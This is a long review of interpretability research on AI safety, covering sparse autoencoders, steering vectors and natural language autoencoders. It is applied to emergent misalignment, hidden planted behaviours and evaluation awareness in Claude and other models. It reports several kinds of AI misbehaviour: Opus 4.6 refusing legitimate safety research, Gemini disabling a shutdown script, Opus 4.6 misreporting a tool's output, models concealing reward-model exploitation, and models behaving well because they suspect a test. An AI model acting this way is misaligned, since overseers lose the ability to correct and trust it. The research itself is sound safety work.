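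Some evidence suggests that features can carry information about decisions when researchers don't rely on labels. Jafari and colleagues applied relevance patching to SAE features in a very small model to find those that help it match verbs to subjects. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took about 1,500 individual neurons to account for half. But performance fell sharply when they removed the part of the model's main activations that the SAEs had failed to reconstruct.

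### Would a better test have helped the dictionaries?

According to the blog post on *Pando*, its negative results are more trustworthy than its positive ones. Each field corresponds to particular words in the prompt, which suits relevance patching because it adds up scores word by word. A hidden tendency to flatter users isn't tied to particular words in this way, so the gains from relevance patching may not carry over to real audits.

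The setup also put SAEs at some disadvantage. As in AuditBench, the researchers used public dictionaries trained on the original model. They did not train new ones, partly because of the cost and partly because training on the task's data might have leaked extra examples. Although this was a discovery task by Peng and colleagues' definition, an SAE's long list of candidate concepts was of little use because every prompt already listed the ten candidates.

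Some errors may also have come from how GPT-5.1 interpreted the tools' output. In one depth-3 model, the rule depended on drivetrain, horsepower and colour. Horsepower had the second-highest importance score, but GPT-5.1 left it out and concluded that the model bought white cars with front-wheel drive, which predicted 75 per cent of new answers. However, presenting the SAE features better made little difference. Five ways of selecting features gave accuracies within about two points of each other. The researchers also had Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, spend about 25 hours trying 78 variants of the auditor. It tried SAE features and dropped them, and its final version was only one or two points more accurate than relevance patching.

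The way researchers plant a behaviour may matter more. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) used seven training methods to give small models the same harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models showed each quirk about equally often. White-box tools still found the quirks much more easily in some models than in others. Mixing the quirk into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how real flaws arise, often made it harder to find. The absolute scores in *Pando* might therefore change with another training method. The study left SAEs out of its main results because they gave little valid signal.

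### Behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary models' replies, mostly to real users' prompts, instead of planting rules. They had an agent edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function with parameters called "max" and "min" in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one.

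In the test, Claude Opus 4.8 read the original exchange and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. On 1,294 such questions about Gemma, its AUROC was 0.814 without tools, 0.812 with an SAE, 0.810 with an activation oracle, and 0.808 with a natural-language autoencoder (a model trained to describe activations in prose). The tools did not help GPT-5.5 either, and the SAE lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 0.793 to 0.746. Results for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, were similar.

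Several possible explanations for the SAEs' poor results in *Pando* don't apply to this test. Gemma 3 27B is more than ten times larger than the model used there, it had no planted rule for the dictionary to miss, and Opus could choose which tokens to examine in up to five calls. Access to the SAE changed some of Opus's answers, usually towards predicting that the edit would have no effect, but the improvements and new mistakes roughly cancelled out.

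Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools' output almost always described both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, which Opus could already see in the exchange, but rarely connected them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included the causal link in three of 479 cases where the edit mattered. This fits the *Pando* finding that such tools are better at showing what a model represents than what drives its answer. The study covered only tools that read activations, so it doesn't show whether relevance patching would have done better.

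Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had suggested the cause of a behaviour, and gave two older Claude models only a description of each behaviour. In at least six of ten attempts at each case, the models named the cause within their first three guesses. This result bears on a common defence of such tools, that they are for suggesting hypotheses rather than choosing between them.

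Marks, who supervised the study, had thought the tools might help, and the results lowered his opinion of them. But in remarks published with *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, he notes that the test included only questions that could be answered by editing a prompt. He still expects interpretability to be most useful where such experiments are very hard to run, for example when a model may have avoided serious harm only because it recognised that it was being tested and didn't say so.

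## The persona features behind emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow bad task also starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. On other subjects, the model then sometimes gave malicious answers, such as praise for dictators. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course, so the flaws alone can't explain it.

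*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) reports one of the most promising results from using SAEs on a safety problem. The researchers wanted to know why training a model on code had changed its answers to unrelated questions. This was easier than an audit in one respect, because they already knew what had gone wrong and still had the model from before the training.

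### Ranking what changed in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues first produced the effect with other kinds of bad data. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them on 44 prompts, such as a request for quick ways to make money. A grader counted an answer as misaligned if it showed intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. In the four subjects with detailed results, the copies trained on wrong answers gave misaligned answers 56 to 71 per cent of the time. A copy trained on insecure code did so about 20 per cent of the time, and the original model never did.

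The SAE had 2.1 million features, of which 64 could be active on any token. The researchers trained it on GPT-4o's base model, the version before chat training, because they expected the concepts behind the effect to form at that stage. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on the 44 prompts, averaged each feature's strength across all tokens, and ranked the features by how much they increased. Like the SAE in AuditBench, this one predates the fine-tuning, so it can't show features new to the fine-tuned model, as a crosscoder might.

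A feature can become more active without causing the misalignment, so the researchers steered the original GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 features and graded the replies. For each of the 40 most harmful features, they tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10 per cent of replies were incoherent.

The feature with the tenth-largest increase had the strongest effect. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from zero to 57 per cent, about the same as after training on bad advice. Subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. The next two features, for sarcastic advice and for satire, raised the original model's score to 43 and 38 per cent.

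### The toxic persona

The researchers named the strongest feature "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters. In chats, it activates on jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character without rules, and its activation distinguishes these from other jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.93. When the researchers steered GPT-4o with the feature, the replies resembled those of a comic-book villain.

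"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" proposes that a model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker during its original training, including some who would give harmful advice. Fine-tuning on bad medical answers rewards the model for imitating such a speaker, because this makes the answers easier to predict. The model then shows the speaker's other habits in conversations about money or politics.

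The researchers tested part of this explanation by adding the toxic persona feature to the original model, without any fine-tuning, and measuring how well the model predicted the training answers. Its predictions improved on all the sets of wrong advice and got worse on almost all the sets of correct advice. Fine-tuning on wrong advice could therefore improve the model's predictions by strengthening this feature, even though the training data contained no villainous characters.

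The toxic persona feature accounts for only part of the effect. GPT-4o steered with this feature scored zero on a test of factual errors, while the copies trained on bad advice scored between 61 and 92 per cent. None of the ten leading features reproduced any fine-tuned model's full pattern of bad behaviour.

Fine-tuning also weakened some features. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that the largest decrease was in a feature that is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Strengthening it again brought both misalignment and incoherence below 1 per cent in every misaligned model. Strengthening many of the other weakened features could also improve a misaligned model, but suppressing them in the original model did little to make it misbehave. Fine-tuning on bad advice therefore seems to weaken the model's usual character as well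 as strengthen worse ones.

### Early warning and repair

The increase in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the models trained on wrong answers from those trained on correct ones. But about half of the misaligned models had been used to choose the feature, and grading the models' replies separated the two groups just as well.

The feature was more informative when the replies looked harmless. Its activation rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when the bad share reached 25 per cent for health advice and 75 per cent for code. The feature's activation also rose in a copy of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests. That copy scored zero on the main test, but on other tests it was more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks. Wang and colleagues suggest using such features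 as an early warning, but they compared this warning only with grading replies. A linear probe or a steering vector might have given the same warning with less computation.

Repairing the models did not require a dictionary. Wang and colleagues took the copy trained on insecure code and retrained it on secure code, with four examples per step. After 30 steps, its misalignment score had fallen from 17.7 to 0.1 per cent. Retraining on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5 per cent after 35 steps, but left the model more likely to write insecure code than retraining on secure code did. Some other kinds of bad behaviour also took longer to fade.

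Such quick repairs may depend on superficial properties of the data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to restore good behaviour, and the model then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model became misaligned again in the second round. They did not examine GPT-4o or any SAE features, so their result casts more doubt on the ease of repair than on the persona explanation.

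### From changes to causes

OpenAI's ranking has two weaknesses as a general debugging tool. It needs a model from before the problem arose, and the features that change most may have little to do with the behaviour. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to avoid both by estimating which features had caused particular replies.

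They sampled a misaligned model repeatedly on the same prompts and collected pairs of replies, one bad and one acceptable. For each reply, they estimated how much less likely it would become if a feature returned to its usual level:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the activation at one token of the prompt, and ā is the average activation over many prompts. The gradient g describes how the loss on the reply responds to small changes in a, and a lower loss means a more likely reply. If g · d is −0.5 for the bad reply and the activation is 2 above average in the feature's direction, then δ is 1. Resetting the feature to its average would therefore raise the loss by about 1 and make the bad reply roughly 2.7 times less likely. If g · d is 0.1 for the acceptable reply, its δ is −0.2. The difference of 1.2 suggests that the feature makes the bad reply more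 likely relative to the acceptable one.

The method averages these differences over tokens and prompts. It is a gradient shortcut like attribution patching and has the same weakness.

The researchers studied a model trained on wrong health advice and used 35 pairs of replies to select the 100 features with the largest difference between paired replies. Compared with the 100 features whose activation had changed most, more of these features could steer a model towards or away from misalignment, and their average effect was larger. The result was similar for a second model, which sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same feature ranked first for both models. Its direction was close to words such as "outrage" and "screaming", and it activated most strongly on heated political arguments. Adding it to a well-behaved model raised misalignment by 53 percentage points and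 undesirable endorsement by 40.

The shared feature is an interesting lead, since few people would have guessed that flattering users and threatening them had a common cause. But the feature may be fairly general. If it makes any reply more extreme, it could increase both behaviours without being the reason either model learned them.

### Finding a direction without a dictionary

A steering vector can also control emergent misalignment. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025) published one in the same month as OpenAI's study. They took a small misaligned model's average activations on misaligned replies and subtracted its average activations on aligned ones. Adding this vector to a well-behaved model made it misaligned, and removing its direction from many differently trained models made them behave better. The same method produced separate directions for particular kinds of misalignment.

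The models for this work came from a companion study by Turner and colleagues, which found that emergent misalignment can occur in models with fewer than a billion parameters and can result from very small changes to the weights. Researchers could therefore study the effect without access to GPT-4o or a dictionary of 2 million features.

Later work supports this simpler approach. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that mean-difference vectors also cause emergent misalignment in Qwen3.5-27B. Misalignment peaked at a moderate steering strength. At a higher strength, only 4 of 313 replies were coherent enough to count.

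Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. Their method starts with the name and a short description of a trait, such as evil or sycophancy. A language model writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it. The vector is the average activation on replies that show the trait minus the average on replies that do not. They found that movement along these vectors during fine-tuning closely tracked changes in the model's character, so the vectors can be used for much the same kind of monitoring as the toxic persona feature.

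Steering a model toward a related trait, such as honesty, can partly reverse emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, training Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice raised its misalignment rate from zero to 40.7 per cent. Steering it with an honesty vector taken from the original model reduced the rate to 24.2 or 20.8 per cent, depending on how the researchers applied the vector.

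These methods differ in what the researchers have to know before they start:

| Method | What it requires | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Persona vector | The name of a trait | One direction for that trait |
| Mean difference between replies | A misaligned model and replies sorted into good and bad | One direction for the bad behaviour |
| Mean difference between models | The model before and after training, and some prompts | One direction with no name |
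| SAE ranking | The model before and after training, some prompts and a dictionary | A list of features with labels |
| SAE attribution | One model, replies sorted into good and bad, and a dictionary | A list of features with labels |

Neither the SAE ranking nor subtracting one model's average activation from the other's requires anyone to name the trait, but the SAE's output is easier to read. Unlike the ranking, SAE attribution requires someone to recognise the bad replies first. Anyone with those sorted replies could also calculate a mean-difference direction.

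Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, combined the two approaches. They subtracted the average activations of the original Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B from those of copies trained on bad medical advice, then looked for SAE features with directions similar to the difference. From the 200 closest in each model, they picked ten that seemed relevant to misalignment, including ones for evil characters, psychological manipulation and sarcasm. Removing these ten considerably reduced misalignment but did not eliminate it. The subtraction detected the change, and the SAE broke it into parts that people could name. None of the chosen features closely matched the direction of the whole change; their cosine similarities with it were only 0.08 to 0.14.

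### The 2026 replication

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated OpenAI's analysis on four open models with public SAEs. They compared each misaligned model with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, so that changes caused by the subject would cancel out. They read the labels of the features that had increased most and chose 126, about a fifth of which made a well-behaved model misaligned. The best feature in Gemma 3 27B raised the model's misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with at most 35 per cent from fine-tuning on bad advice. In Qwen2.5 7B, the best feature reached only 16 per cent.

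Strengthening features that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced misalignment. In Gemma 2 9B, strengthening a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty reduced it from 27.5 to 1.25 per cent. But features that could cause misalignment were not always good at removing it, which suggests that steering and fine-tuning can produce similar behaviour in different ways.

Vetter and colleagues also used the features to investigate where the personas came from. They searched a million web pages for those that most strongly activated 23 of the harmful features, and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. Training on these human-written pages did not make models coherently misaligned, even after some reformatting of the text. But training Gemma 3 on questions and answers that a language model wrote from the pages raised its misalignment to 10.4 per cent, compared with 4.0 per cent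 for questions and answers written from random pages. Both the subject matter and the form of the data therefore contributed. The pages came from a public collection, so they may not be the ones the models originally learned from.

The percentages in these studies are hard to compare. Betley and colleagues' model gave misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on a broader set of 48. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, warn that the rates also depend on the judge and on the thresholds for counting an answer. Across eight models and 13 training datasets, they found that models with similar overall rates could misbehave in very different ways. This supports Wang and colleagues' finding that no single feature reproduces a misaligned model, and is a reason to be cautious about representing misalignment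 with a single direction.

### Hypothesis, proof or label

Wang and colleagues could have thought of personas without the SAE, just by reading a model's reasoning. They also trained o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding it for bad answers. It sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character or referred to well-known jailbreak personas such as "AntiGPT". The SAE was more helpful for GPT-4o, which wrote no such reasoning. The SAE also added less obvious details, such as the role of sarcasm and the weakening of the assistant's usual character.

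A variation on OpenAI's ranking provides the best evidence that researchers could get the hypothesis from an SAE alone. The original ranking used 44 test prompts already known to bring out the bad behaviour, which gave the method an advantage, so Wang and colleagues repeated it using only 100 examples from each set of bad training data. The toxic persona feature ranked 58th, and three sarcasm features were also in the top 75. Someone reading the top 100 labels would have seen a warning before anyone had observed the wider misbehaviour.

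Vetter and colleagues found that most of the 200 features with the largest increases had nothing to do with alignment, and that a feature's position in the ranking did not predict its effect. When they steered three of the models with random features from the same 200, average misalignment was at most 0.2 per cent, compared with 2 to 5 per cent for features they had chosen by label. Selecting candidates therefore depended heavily on the labels. But Vetter and colleagues already knew from OpenAI's study to look for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation, so their task was easier than an auditor's would be.

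The causal evidence depends on steering, which works with any suitable direction, and the most direct test of the persona explanation used no SAE. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gave Qwen2.5 14B the same replies under two descriptions of the speaker, one reckless and one careful. The differences in activations defined a small set of persona directions before any fine-tuning. Blocking these directions throughout training on bad data reduced misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero, while blocking random ones made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model raised its misalignment to as much as 45.4 per cent.

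Nadaf's experiment shows that the personas matter while the model is learning, whereas OpenAI's steering tests acted on models that were already trained. However, blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, which limits its use as a way to prevent emergent misalignment. Nadaf also had to choose which trait to study, and chose recklessness a year after OpenAI's SAE work had pointed to personas. In this case, the SAE mainly contributed a specific hypothesis and readable labels, and simpler methods could confirm the hypothesis once researchers knew what to test.

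## Evaluation awareness and the assessment of frontier models

The persona features helped explain bad behaviour that researchers had already seen. A developer assessing a new model before release has a different problem, because good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. One reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. If a model behaves well partly because it suspects a test, its developer will underestimate how often it would misbehave in real use.

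Anthropic ran into this problem in 2025 with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It tests its models in invented scenarios, which it calls synthetic honeypots, that tempt them to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of their own misconduct. Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved in 100 of these scenarios, but more than 80 per cent of the time it remarked that the situation looked like a test. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it, so discarding those replies might not be enough. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* therefore includes a study of the model's internals, which Anthropic believed was the first such audit of a frontier model before release. According to a passage that Simon Willison quotes, Anthropic later withheld the full results of one set of scenarios for Claude Haiku 4.5 because it did not trust them to represent real behaviour.

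### The features that grew

Anthropic trained an SAE on the middle layer of a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. After checking that the SAE also worked on other saved versions, Anthropic ranked the features by how much they had increased between an early version and the final model, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-4o.

A feature for fake or suspicious content increased most on the honeypots and on a set of scenarios about sabotaging research. On a set about blackmail, the ten features that increased most included ones for machine-generated text, fiction, and writing about AI safety. Feature activations changed very little on ordinary documents. For the honeypots, Anthropic measured the features only on the prompts, so the increase could not have come from the model's own remarks about tests.

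Anthropic's researchers still had to pick out the interesting features. They chose four related to artificial scenarios and wrote the labels by hand, but the top ten for the honeypots also included features for colons in structured data, JavaScript code and the ends of polite requests. The researchers already knew from the model's replies that it often suspected a test. The SAE added evidence that related concepts had grown stronger even while the model was only reading the scenario. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but they warned that this doesn't rule out deception.

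A method without a dictionary gave similar evidence. Logit diff amplification exaggerates the difference between an old and a new model. For each possible next token, it combines the two models' scores:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

If the word "test" scores 1 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and α is 1, the amplified score is 3. If no other scores differ, the odds of the word are about 2.7 times those in the new model. Text sampled this way mentioned tests more often and earlier, including in one case where Sonnet 4.5 itself had not mentioned one. It also showed that the new model had become blunter.

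### Suppressing the suspicion

To find out whether the suspicion affected behaviour, Anthropic subtracted various directions from the model's activations at every token. Ten were SAE features: the four already chosen and six more, including one for living in a simulation or dream. The other four were steering vectors, each computed from the last tokens of a single pair of short prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". As a control, Anthropic also subtracted ten random SAE features, scaled to the same length as the chosen ones.

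In the honeypot scenarios, suppressing any of the 14 chosen directions made the model mention tests less often, and suppressing some of them made it misbehave. The table also includes two other sets of scenarios.

| Scenarios | Mentioned a test, without steering | Misbehaved, without steering | Highest rate of misbehaviour with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
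| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Most directions produced misbehaviour on 0 to 5 per cent of the honeypots. The random features reduced mentions of tests by less and never produced misbehaviour, so the result probably wasn't just the effect of disturbing the model.

Recognising tests seems to explain only part of Sonnet 4.5's improvement. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved on about 11 per cent of the honeypots and more than 40 per cent of the research scenarios, and none of the steering directions made Sonnet 4.5 misbehave that often. However, steering may not have removed all of the model's suspicion, so Sonnet 4.5 could misbehave more often in real use than it did in these tests.

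In one honeypot, company emails reveal that the AI has been sharing the company's techniques with students, and it has a chance to delete the files without leaving a record. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused, without mentioning a test. When Anthropic suppressed a vector that contrasted a test with a conversation, the model deleted the files. An unspoken suspicion that it was being tested may therefore have contributed to the refusal. But the steered model did not discuss the deletion at all, whereas unsteered models that misbehave in these scenarios usually do, so the steering may instead have damaged its reasoning.

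Anthropic also checked whether the four original features predicted behaviour without steering. It used 1,000 replies from the earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among replies that did not mention a test, the features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance.

### SAE features against simple steering

The results show no clear advantage for the SAE features over the steering vectors. In a further experiment with 50 longer scenarios run by an automated auditor, the SAE feature for fake content and the steering vector from the fictional and real prompts stood out. Suppressing either one increased several kinds of bad behaviour, mostly going along with harmful instructions. The comparison was rough, because Anthropic gave all the SAE features, but not the steering vectors, the same length and tuned the strengths by trial and error. The random controls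 also matched only the SAE features in length.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites the case as an example of interpretability having an impact, but credits the success to subtracting the difference between "a single pair of prompts". Nanda's team writes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that "SAEs did not beat steering", although researchers had put great effort into SAEs partly in the hope of finding cleaner directions.

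This is a fair reading of the steering results, but it leaves out the SAE's earlier role. Anthropic had two reasons for focusing on evaluation awareness, the ranking of features and the growing number of remarks about tests. Nanda also attributes the model's perfect score to its recognising the tests, which goes further than Anthropic's conclusion.

Anthropic could not check whether steering had revealed Sonnet 4.5's true behaviour, because nobody knew how the model would have behaved if the scenarios had been real. Hua and colleagues (2025) built a case where they knew how the model behaved in ordinary use. They trained a model to add type hints, which are optional notes about data types, to its Python code during tests but not in ordinary use. They also taught it that a particular cue always meant a test. A steering vector made the model write code as if it were in ordinary use, even when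 the cue was present. They computed the vector from the original model, before this training, without a dictionary. However, the trained behaviour was harmless and artificial, and evaluation awareness that develops over a model's whole training may be harder to remove.

### Sparse features in later system cards

Anthropic used SAE features to monitor the training of Claude Opus 4.6, according to the model's 2026 system card. An automated pipeline wrote contrasting pairs of texts for concepts such as deception, distress and evaluation awareness, and found features that distinguished them. Anthropic tracked those features on a sample of training transcripts, and Claude reviewed the transcripts they flagged. One group of evaluation-awareness features was active for a genuine reason in about 1 in 1,000 reinforcement learning transcripts. From these transcripts, Anthropic identified training tasks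 that made the model suspicious, including one with an empty database and one that asked for a proof of a false theorem.

The model had usually mentioned its suspicion in these transcripts, so a text search could have found many of them. Since Anthropic already had contrasting examples of each concept, it could also have trained linear probes, which did better than SAE features in the 2025 tests. Anthropic does not compare probes with SAE features in its account of the pipeline.

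The features were also useful for investigating individual replies, but they could mislead. Opus 4.6 sometimes misreported what a software tool had returned. In one test, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491, and the model claimed that it had returned 491. Features for bugs and deception were active, so the researchers suspected an intention to deceive. An attribution graph instead suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question, and that this earlier answer outweighed the tool's result. The deception features became active after the model had given the answer. When the researchers had the model write the user's next message, it produced questions such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?". The model apparently registered that its report was false, but this did not cause the misreport.

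Nanda's team answered a similar question about Gemini 2.5 Pro without examining its internals. While working on maths problems, the model sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its written reasoning suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutdown came first, it always complied. The features and the graph, by contrast, addressed something about Opus 4.6's false report that the text did not explain.

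Anthropic also used SAE features to study refusals. Opus 4.6 refused 14 per cent of reasonable requests for help with AI safety research, compared with around 60 per cent for the Claude 4.5 models. For example, it refused to help make tests more realistic, on the grounds that this would undermine safety testing. This reason made so little sense that the researchers wondered whether it was a cover story. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the prompt before the model replied, which suggested that it had mistaken the request for a harmful one. Rewording a request often avoided the refusal, so prompting alone supported much the same explanation.

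Anthropic also repeated the suppression experiment on Opus 4.6. According to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, misbehaviour rose modestly, mainly as cooperation with misuse. Anthropic offers two interpretations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest. Or suspecting a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case it would be equally suspicious of a real attempt, and the suppression makes it look worse than it is.

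Monitoring with SAE features continued with Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on that model's system card, adds reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) to the list of monitored concepts. A companion page, *White-Box Interpretability*, lists features for "strategic manipulation" and for guilt over wrongdoing. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier models. Its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though this had affected its behaviour only modestly so far.

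### Natural language autoencoders

An SAE compresses an activation into a short list of features and then rebuilds it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do the same with a few paragraphs of text in place of the features. They start with two copies of the model they want to study. One copy, the verbalizer V, receives an activation h in place of a token's embedding and writes a description z. The other, the reconstructor R, reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training makes this loss small, averaged over many activations:

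L = ‖h − R(z)‖²

The reconstructor is trained by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours those that give the best reconstruction. The loss does not reward descriptions for being true or readable, and in some early runs the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of texts written by Claude Opus 4.5. After this stage, the reconstruction typically explains 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and full training raises this to between 60 and 80 per cent. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French lowers the figure only slightly, so they don't seem to contain a hidden code.

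Anthropic used the method before releasing Opus 4.6, when early versions sometimes answered English messages in another language. For one message that got a Russian reply, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the only obvious clue, the word "vodka". The model still replied in Russian when researchers changed the drink to champagne. An SAE feature for Russia also became active at that early point. The researchers guessed that some training examples had translated prompts but untranslated replies, and later found such examples. A search for English prompts with replies in other languages would have found them without either tool, but only if someone had thought to run it.

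The descriptions also gave a new way to measure evaluation awareness. In a blackmail test where Opus 4.6 behaved well and did not mention being tested, one description read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if the description of any of them referred to a test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports rates of 16 per cent on a test of destructive actions while coding, 26 per cent on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and below 1 per cent on real conversations.

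These percentages depend on the counting rule, since checking more tokens would raise them. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than it appeared in the model's own text, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. The comparisons between conditions are more convincing. Awareness fell or stayed level when the researchers made prompts more realistic, and it rose or fell as expected when they steered the model towards or away from suspicion. They acknowledge that a linear probe, or asking the model afterwards, might also detect unspoken awareness. However, a model could answer falsely, and even an honest answer could mislead if the model recognised the test only once asked.

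### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the auditing game in which a model secretly exploits errors in reward models. The target was a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on invented documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, including a liking for chocolate in recipes. It had then learned to act on 47 of them and to conceal why. To win, the auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the common cause of the odd behaviours, not just the behaviours themselves.

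Without access to the training data, the auditor won 12 to 15 per cent of the time with a natural language autoencoder and less than 3 per cent without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs did not reliably help in any condition. They provided features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that the model was exploiting a reward model, which the natural language autoencoder's output sometimes stated explicitly.

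The autoencoder had an advantage, though. Both tools learned from general text that did not include the invented documents, but the autoencoder began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained what that model had learned from those documents. In an earlier version of the game, auditors could succeed with an SAE trained on the altered model's training data, but failed with one that had not seen the documents. Starting from a copy is a reasonable choice in a real audit, where the developer has the model. But the result doesn't show that text always describes activations better than features do.

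The researchers also trained both tools at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. Autoencoders trained at a later layer revealed individual biases but not their common cause. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, search alone worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

### False details and high costs

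The descriptions often contain false details. For a couplet about a carrot, one description included a line about a white jacket that appears nowhere in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme of a text were more often true than specific ones, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. But they could check only claims about the text, not those that attribute a suspicion or a plan to the model. The verbalizer is also a capable language model, so it might infer something that the activation does not contain.

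Reinforcement learning for a 27-billion-parameter model took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours, after the initial training on summaries. Using the tool also takes a lot of compute, because it writes about 500 tokens for every activation. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about 5 million tokens, and the researchers consider much longer transcripts impractical. They also rule out running the tool on every token during reinforcement learning, but suggest that SAEs or linear probes might need little enough compute for this.

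### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also from Anthropic, introduces a much simpler tool, the Jacobian lens. It shows which words an activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later in the text. The older logit lens works badly in earlier layers, because they can represent a concept differently from the last layer. The Jacobian lens first applies a correction:

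J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

Here h is the activation at the layer being studied, and h_final is the last layer's activation at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how a slight change in h would affect h_final. The researchers average it over many tokens in 1,000 ordinary texts, which gives one matrix, J, for each layer. To read an activation, they multiply it by J and pass the result to the model's usual final step, which scores every token in the vocabulary.

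Suppose the last layer of a two-dimensional model uses (1, 0) for "real" and (0, 1) for "fake", while a middle layer uses them the other way round. The logit lens reads the middle-layer activation (2, 0) as "real". If the later layers swap the two coordinates, J also swaps them, turning (2, 0) into (0, 2), so the Jacobian lens correctly reads "fake".

During safety tests of Sonnet 4.5, the lens sometimes showed words such as "fake" and "fictional", and removing the corresponding directions could make the model misbehave. Anthropic had found something similar with SAE features a year earlier, but the lens doesn't require training a dictionary or labeling features. In a model trained to satisfy the biases of reward models, the lens also showed "reward" and "bias", the kind of concept that the SAE had missed in the auditing test.

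The lens also needs little compute or code. *JLence*, an independent reproduction for models with up to 9 billion parameters, ran on a laptop and took a few hundred lines of code. In its basic form, however, the lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers. In October 2026, Anthropic described an improved version that still uses one matrix per layer but groups similar activations and discards groups that give poor readings.

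### Replacement or cross-check

Natural language autoencoders already look like a better choice than SAEs for forming a first hypothesis about a strange reply, if the developer can afford them. Their output can connect several ideas in a sentence, whereas an SAE gives a list of separate features that someone has to interpret. But a plausible sentence may still be a wrong explanation. In the tests by Karvonen and colleagues described earlier, neither tool helped a strong model predict which prompt changes would alter a behaviour.

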